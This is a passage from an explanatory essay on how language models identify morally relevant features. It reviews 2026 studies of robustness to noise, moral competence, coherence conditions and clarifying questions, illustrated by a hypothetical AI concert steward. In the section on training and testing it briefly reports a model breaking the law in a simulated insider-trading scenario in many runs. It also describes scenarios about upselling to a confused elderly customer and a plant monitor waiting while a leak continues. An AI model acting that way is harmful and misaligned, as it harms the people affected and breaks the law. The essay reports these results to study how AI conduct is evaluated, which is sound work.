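A similarity of 1 means the two lists match completely. As a baseline, the researchers compared each model's lists for unrelated cases, which averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The lists for original and noisy versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. All eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored well above their own baselines for every kind of noise. A ninth, much weaker model scored near or below its baseline for several kinds, so the test can detect at least some failures.

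The noise often changed how many features a model listed. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues think this mostly reflects how finely the models divided up the same content, but they accept that some of the changes may be moral ones that their measure is too coarse to detect.

A high average similarity doesn't show that a model kept the most important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features for the original case. With the noise it loses one, and the other nine match perfectly. If the lost feature has a similarity of 0.61 to the closest one remaining, the average is (9 × 1 + 0.61) / 10, or 0.96, even if the lost feature is the only one that should decide the case. If the model lost five of the ten, the average would be about 0.81, which is within the range of the eight models' scores. Real lists rarely match perfectly, so the models probably lost far fewer than half.

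The new test is also easier than the cat-rescue experiment in one important way. The researchers accepted a case only if it contained enough words that people associate with morality, and they preferred the clearest examples of each moral concern. The noisy versions keep those words and add other details around them. So a model can pass by finding the moral words, whereas a reader of Ethan's story has to infer possible neglect from thin children and worn clothes. The 2026 results are good evidence that strong models can ignore distractions, but much weaker evidence that they can find morally relevant features that the text doesn't state explicitly.

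That may reconcile most of the findings. Shaw and colleagues tested mainly small models, which often had to answer without reasoning, while Kilov, Guyot and colleagues tested large ones at a high reasoning setting. Progress between generations of models may also have contributed to the difference. None of the studies described here tested a model released after July 2026.

### Right answers for the right reasons

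A model that identifies the relevant features every time might still not use them. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

Suppose two models both let the sick woman at the concert go first. One lets her go because she urgently needs the toilet, and the other because kind answers usually follow the word "sick" in its training data. They will agree about most queues, but the second may also let a man go first because he says he is sick of waiting. Knowing whether a model is competent therefore helps predict what it will do in unfamiliar cases.

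UAB Reporter (2026) discusses the paper with one of its authors, the philosopher Joshua May, and describes three obstacles to testing for competence.

Models can imitate good answers without understanding them, because their training data includes most of the existing test questions and what people wrote about them. Researchers therefore need new questions, including some designed to make imitation fail. Models also give different answers when the format changes. In one study, they sometimes gave opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

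Another obstacle is that many considerations interact. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The researchers propose varying many relevant and irrelevant details within each question. For the concert queue, a tester could change the colour of the jacket, which a competent model should ignore, and separately add an empty toilet nearby, which it should take into account.

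The 2026 test of noisy cases includes only changes that shouldn't matter. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass it by giving the same stock answer to every case. Their minimum scores partly guard against this, because stock answers would also be similar for unrelated cases. Adding changes that should matter would check for stock answers more directly, and would also test whether a model can tell when a feature counts in one case but not in another. The testers would still have to decide which changes are relevant.

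The third obstacle is pluralism, which better questions won't remove. People in different cultures disagree about what matters, as they did about the family who ate their dog. A model that lists degradation as a relevant feature of that case would be right by some people's standards and wrong by others'. Haas and colleagues suggest that different cultures may need their own tests of moral competence. The studies above don't provide such tests, because the raters in the paired comparisons lived mostly in North America and Britain, and the 2026 test uses English cases and a Western theory of moral concerns.

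May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The evidence supports the weaker claim that existing tests haven't shown that current systems have it.

### Noticing without being asked

In all three studies of lists, the models were told to look for moral considerations. In the cat-rescue experiment, for example, they were told that the questions would be about moral aspects of a story and were asked for up to five morally relevant features. Joan in the subway car and the dental students with their recorded conversations had no such hint, which made their task much harder.

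A comparable test for a language model would give it Ethan's story, ask for something else, such as a short note explaining why the home is unsuitable for a cat, and check whether the note mentions the children. A model could easily list possible neglect when asked for the morally relevant features and still write a polite note that mentions only clutter and cat hair.

The closest evidence is the difference between each model's two scores in Zhu and Lazar's table. The leading models captured 12 to 20 percentage points more of the philosophers' points when asked for a list of criteria than they did in their own analyses. For the small models, the difference was 25 to 33 percentage points. So the small models seem nearly as good as the leading ones at producing considerations on request, but much worse at bringing them up in an analysis. Some of the difference may come from the marking, since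 the two scores used different questions. The difference also understates the problem, because even the analyses were responses to an explicit moral dilemma. Models might bring up fewer considerations still when responding to an ordinary request for help.

Testers would also need to count false alarms. A model that added a warning about child neglect to every note about a cat would never miss a real case, but people would soon stop reading its warnings. Moral sensitivity requires staying silent about most things, and tests that only reward listing more concerns can't measure that.

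Silence is ambiguous, too, because a model that leaves the children out of its note may have missed them, or noticed them and kept to the task. A tester could ask afterwards whether anything in the story was worrying. But a good answer wouldn't show which had happened, because the question would prompt the model to look again, as a nudge from Joan would prompt John.

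## What the lack of a single account means for designing AI

Imagine that the concert venue installs an AI steward, which watches the toilet queue through a camera and can ask people to let somebody go ahead. Its designers have no general theory of how people identify morally relevant features, so they can't build one into it. Someone who finds this alarming might argue as follows:

1. A machine that acts among people must find the morally relevant features of the situations it meets.
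2. Nobody has a general theory of how people find them.
3. Without such a theory, nobody can build the ability into a machine.
4. Without such a theory, nobody can check whether a machine has the ability.
5. So nobody can safely let such a machine act among people.

How many morally relevant features a machine has to identify depends on its job. A turnstile that opens for anyone with a ticket can ignore everything else, because its designers have decided what matters and staff handle the exceptions. The steward can't work that way, because it will meet people who are ill, drunk, lost or merely pushy. A general-purpose assistant can't either. Most of the theories considered so far start from features that somebody has already picked out, which also fits the premise that there is no general theory.

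The claim that nobody can build the ability without a theory of it is much weaker. Parents teach children to notice distress without knowing how children learn it. Zhu and Lazar recall that many people believed machines would need a hand-coded moral theory, values inferred from people's choices, or some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. Instead, models acquired a good deal of moral reasoning through training on huge amounts of text, then on instructions and human feedback. Researchers dispute how good that reasoning is, but even a modest ability shows that developers can train a model to do something nobody can explain.

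The lack of a single account makes it harder to check whether an AI system can identify morally relevant features. Examiners test dental students' moral sensitivity without a theory of how the students do it, but they assume that a student who passes will show the same ability later, with a patient who phrases things differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we often invoke competence to explain human performance. We can't yet assume that a language model that passes a test will show the same ability when the phrasing changes.

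It is also unclear who should mark a model's answers. Kilov and colleagues used neither language models nor people as markers, and they cite estimates suggesting that 30 to 90 percent of online survey responses may be compromised. They measured consistency instead, but that doesn't show that a model's answers were right.

Designers can build the ability to identify morally relevant features without a theory of it, and can partly test the result. But they can't know how far a test result generalizes. A theory could show which untested situations resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter. Without one, a system's good performance on a thousand evenings at a concert hall is weak evidence of how it will perform in a hospital waiting room. For this reason, the *Nature* roadmap, which UAB quotes, argues that proof of moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance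 at scale".

### Whether to copy people

Even with a complete theory of how people identify morally relevant features, it might be wrong to build an AI that follows it. People overlook a stranger's discomfort and become less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, and a steward that copied them exactly would do the same. The steward needs to model these mistakes if it has to predict whether the queue will complain, but it would do better not to make them itself when deciding who goes first.

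Kierans and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two problems. In the *value problem*, a model has to predict the probability of each judgment about a moral question in a given group of people. In the *norm problem*, it has to produce a judgment and a justification that follows from applying the principles of a moral theory to the morally relevant features of the question.

A model can solve either problem without solving the other. Suppose 60 percent of concert-goers would let a drunk woman who is about to be sick skip the queue. A model that predicts 60 percent has solved the value problem for this case, even if it can't explain why she should go first. Another model might correctly derive from a strict theory of personal responsibility that she must wait, though most of the concert-goers would disagree.

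Kierans and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on the value problem, and they propose writing moral theories in a shared formal language so that experts can check whether a model applies them properly. As early examples, they cite Hammerton, who describes theories by the abstract properties they prioritize, and Tennant and others, who turn theories into reward functions for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other.

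This would make some errors much easier to detect but would help less with finding features. The definition of the norm problem already contains the phrase "the morally relevant features of *q*", so it takes them as given. A theory can specify which kinds of feature count, such as suffering, but the steward would still have to work out that a hand over the mouth is a sign of nausea. A prisoner's dilemma avoids this difficulty because it contains little besides moves and payoffs.

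Moral theories also differ on which facts are relevant. A utilitarian counts each minute of extra waiting, a Kantian asks whether anyone is being treated merely as a means, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. Designers could avoid choosing between these theories by having the steward consider any fact that is relevant under at least one serious theory. That seems a sensible way to avoid omissions, but the list would be long, and the theories would still differ on how to use it.

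### Whose standards apply

Designers who want to follow ordinary moral opinion have to decide which opinion. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, distinguish how people think a human should act, how they think a machine should act, and how they think a designer should program the machine. They asked 1,002 adults in the United States about a train with no brakes and four miners aboard. Switching it to a side rail would save the four and kill one other miner. Each participant judged one of four agents:

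| Agent whom participants judged | Permissible to switch | Should switch |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to switch | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People's judgments of the robot and the repairman did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Approval was lower when the story mentioned the robot's engineers, although every robot has a programmer and nothing else about the accident had changed. The evidence for this drop is moderate. Of the four lower approval figures, only the 61.8 percent is clearly significantly different from the repairman's. The evidence is stronger when the comparison is with the robot whose engineers were not mentioned, especially for judgments about what the agent should do.

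Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may be troubled that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, or they may object to handing such a decision to a machine at all. Either way, participants treated a fact about the machine's origin as morally relevant. A theory based entirely on how people judge one another would leave that fact out.

The same could happen at the concert. Letting a sick stranger go ahead of you is a single act of kindness, but a venue that programs its steward to let through anyone who looks ill has made a policy, and some people will soon learn to look ill. The risk of faking is therefore relevant to the designers' decision, though it was hardly relevant to yours.

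### Acting on what people would agree to

In 2025, Levine and colleagues turned resource-rational contractualism from a theory of how people judge into a target for AI design. The system picks the method *m*, such as following a rule or simulating a bargain, that maximizes the expected value of

(product of everyone's gains under *m*) − (cost of using *m*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that following the rule "Wait your turn" yields a product of 6 and takes 1 unit of effort, while simulating a bargain yields 8 and takes 4. Subtracting effort from the product gives 5 for the rule and 4 for bargaining, so the rule is better. If the stakes are ten times higher and the effort stays the same, bargaining is better, by 76 to 59.

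The approach has an advantage in interpreting rules. If a sign reads "Emergency vehicles only", an ordinary car carrying medical staff to an emergency should perhaps be allowed in, but an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend should not. A system that infers the sign's purpose can identify why the passengers matter more than the vehicle.

Levine and colleagues tried the idea on four language models with 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent may open a protected file when the research collaborator who owns it is unreachable. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and bargaining gave the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text. When the models could choose a method, accuracy and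 length fell in between.

These results show that models can follow the method, but not that the method gives the right answers. The researchers set the correct answer to each case themselves, and always chose the one that contractualism recommends. In the bargaining prompt, they even told the models to ignore prior assumptions about rights and virtue. They also told the models to list everyone involved and, in the prompt for choosing a method, to consider how unusual the case was. Both of these last two instructions leave the model to identify the relevant features, just as the psychological theory leaves this to the person.

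### Requiring coherence first

Another approach postpones the choice of moral target. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, argue that a system has to behave coherently before it can follow anybody's values. They propose four conditions that testers can check without asking people for the right answers:

- *Verdict stability*: rewording a case doesn't change the verdict.
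- *Monotonicity*: as one factor increases, such as the amount of harm, the verdicts move in one direction or stay put. They don't go back and forth.
- *Decisiveness*: the system doesn't choose as if by tossing a coin.
- *Pareto viability*: the system doesn't pick an option when everyone affected prefers another and the relevant authorities permit it.

To measure stability, they compare five wordings of a case. At a single level of harm, the score amounts to

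S = 1 − √(V / 0.30)

where V is the variance between the five wordings after subtracting what chance would produce, and 0.30 is the largest variance possible. Suppose the steward lets the sick woman go first in 90, 90, 90, 50 and 30 percent of 100 runs each. V is then about 0.078, and S is 0.49. If all five rates were 90 percent, S would be 1.

Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, a system monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. In the others, a support agent considers selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and an agent for a financial service decides how fully to answer a question about data. No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Rewording alone shifted one model's verdicts by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine shifted by more than 50 points at least once.

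GPT-5.4 was among them, with a shift of 97 points. Yet in the 2026 test of noisy cases, its lists of morally relevant features stayed fairly similar when irrelevant material surrounded the case. These results could both be true for either of two reasons. Libert and colleagues chose dilemmas in which both options are defensible, so a small change in how the model weighed the same features could reverse its verdict. Or the model may find features when asked to list them but miss them while doing a job. Neither study shows which explanation is right, and a designer needs to know.

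The conditions are also easier to meet than they look. A steward that always says "Wait your turn" scores perfectly on stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. If it makes an exception whenever the whole queue and the manager approve, it also scores perfectly on Pareto viability, even if it never considers whether anyone is ill. Similarly, in the chemical plant case, several models did what the engineer asked however high the stakes were, and scored close to 1. Libert and colleagues regard that as a legitimate success because they claim to measure only coherence. They also warn that training a model to maximize the score could make it rigid, and recommend using the conditions only as a check.

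The tests also require judgments about relevance. The researchers had to decide that their five wordings preserved every relevant feature, which is the same kind of judgment as listing the features, though usually much easier.

### Relying on training and testing

Developers can instead keep training models on varied cases and test them as widely as possible. This approach produced the abilities models already have, and it requires no agreement about moral theory. Its main drawback is that developers can't be sure where those abilities stop. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for coherence at the chemical plant and 0.21 at the financial service, so its developers would have learned little about one job by testing it in the other.

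Even a model's settings can change how it behaves. In an older scenario about insider trading, Libert and colleagues changed only the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3 percent of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3 percent at 0.6. Testers therefore have to examine the whole system as people will use it, including its settings and tools.

How much further training can help depends on what causes the instability, and the data from Libert and colleagues fit two explanations. A model may have a consistent underlying policy that odd wording obscures, in which case training on many wordings should help. Or it may have no underlying policy, only responses to particular wordings, in which case they think that training its outputs would never be enough and designers would have to rely on restrictions around the model.

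Designers can combine approaches. Training can supply the ability to identify morally relevant features, and the coherence conditions can catch some of its failures. Simulated agreement is more useful for proposing exceptions to a rule than for making the final decision, because a missing party is hard to detect from inside the simulation.

### Changing one fact at a time

A more direct check is to change one fact about a case and see whether the verdict responds as it should. Suppose the steward's designers give it written descriptions of the concert queue and run each one 100 times. All of these numbers are invented:

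| Change to the description | Should it make a difference? | Runs in which the woman goes first |
|---|---|---|
| None: she is about to be sick | – | 92 |
| Her jacket is red instead of green | No | 91 |
| "About to vomit" replaces "about to be sick" | No | 61 |
| She is well and wants to get back to the bar | Yes, she should wait | 14 |
| There is an empty toilet right beside her | Yes, she should use it | 90 |
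| The small child ahead of her cannot hold on | Yes, her claim is weaker | 67 |

With 100 runs each, two rates near 90 percent can easily differ by seven or eight points by chance, so the jacket made no detectable difference. The steward responds properly to the woman's and the child's needs. But it depends too much on a particular phrase and doesn't take the empty toilet into account, so the designers have two things to fix. They don't know whether the steward overlooked the toilet or noticed it and gave it no weight, so they should also ask it, in separate runs, which facts affect who should go first.

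This test requires agreement about particular changes, but no theory of how people identify features. Nearly everyone agrees about the jacket, but people disagree about whether it matters that the woman has been drinking. The test is still useful in the second case because it shows how the steward treats drinkers, and the venue can then decide whether to accept that.

Testers who change facts one at a time will miss those that matter only in combination. Twelve facts form only 66 pairs, but trying every larger combination is rarely practical, so testers have to choose the promising ones from experience.

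The descriptions also include only what somebody thought to write down. Before the steward gives any instructions, the venue could run it silently alongside a human steward for some weeks and review every case where only one of them would have stepped in. This would test it on everything that happens there, including arguments about parking, and would show both its false alarms and its omissions.

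### Asking for missing facts

Sometimes the relevant fact isn't in the scene at all, and the best thing to do is ask. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a system to do this. It works with Delphi, an earlier model that rates a described act as bad, OK or good:

1. The system reads a short description, such as "offering someone a cup of coffee", and generates a question.
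2. A second model imagines two answers, one that supports the usual judgment and one that weakens it.
3. Delphi rates the act again with each answer added.
4. The further apart the two ratings are, the larger the reward for asking that question.

The question "Who did you offer it to?" gets a large reward because offering coffee to a colleague is fine but offering it to a toddler is not. "When did you offer it?" gets very little. Pyatkin and colleagues measure the distance between ratings with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical ratings to 1 for completely different ones. Suppose Delphi's probabilities for bad, OK and good are 5, 15 and 80 percent for the colleague and 85, 10 and 5 percent for the toddler. The divergence is then about 0.60. If the probabilities are 5, 25 and 70 percent for morning and 5, 30 and 65 percent for afternoon, it is about 0.002.

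Under this working definition, a missing fact is relevant if learning it could change the verdict. Evaluators said whether they could think of one answer to each question that would support their judgment and another that would reverse it. The system scored 0.44 out of 1 on this measure, compared with 0.37 for a simpler system that always asked why. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the first two questions could generally bring out the most important missing facts.

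The definition is only as good as the verdicts it relies on. Another version generated many questions and picked the one that most divided Delphi's ratings. The answers changed Delphi's verdict more often, 33 percent of the time against 25 percent, but people rated the questions lower, at 0.35, so the features that changed Delphi's verdicts were not quite the ones that mattered to people. Most of the people who supplied the questions and judgments were also in the United States.

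The steward could learn a lot by asking the woman, "Are you all right?" But it has to notice her first, and she can't answer many questions if she is about to throw up.

### Handing cases to people

When a case is unfamiliar, the steward can call a member of staff. Levine and colleagues also recommend bringing in the people affected when a new situation involves several parties and needs a definite agreement. Either step causes delay, which can be serious. In the simulated chemical plant, the leak continues while the system waits for approval.

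Deciding when to call a person is harder. A steward that misses the hand over the woman's mouth will classify the queue as ordinary, so its designers shouldn't rely only on the steward to flag unusual cases. They could make it pass the decision to a person whenever different wordings of the same scene produce different verdicts, and have staff review a random sample of the cases it classified as routine. They could also put a call button beside the queue, so that anyone who notices what the steward has missed can fetch a person.
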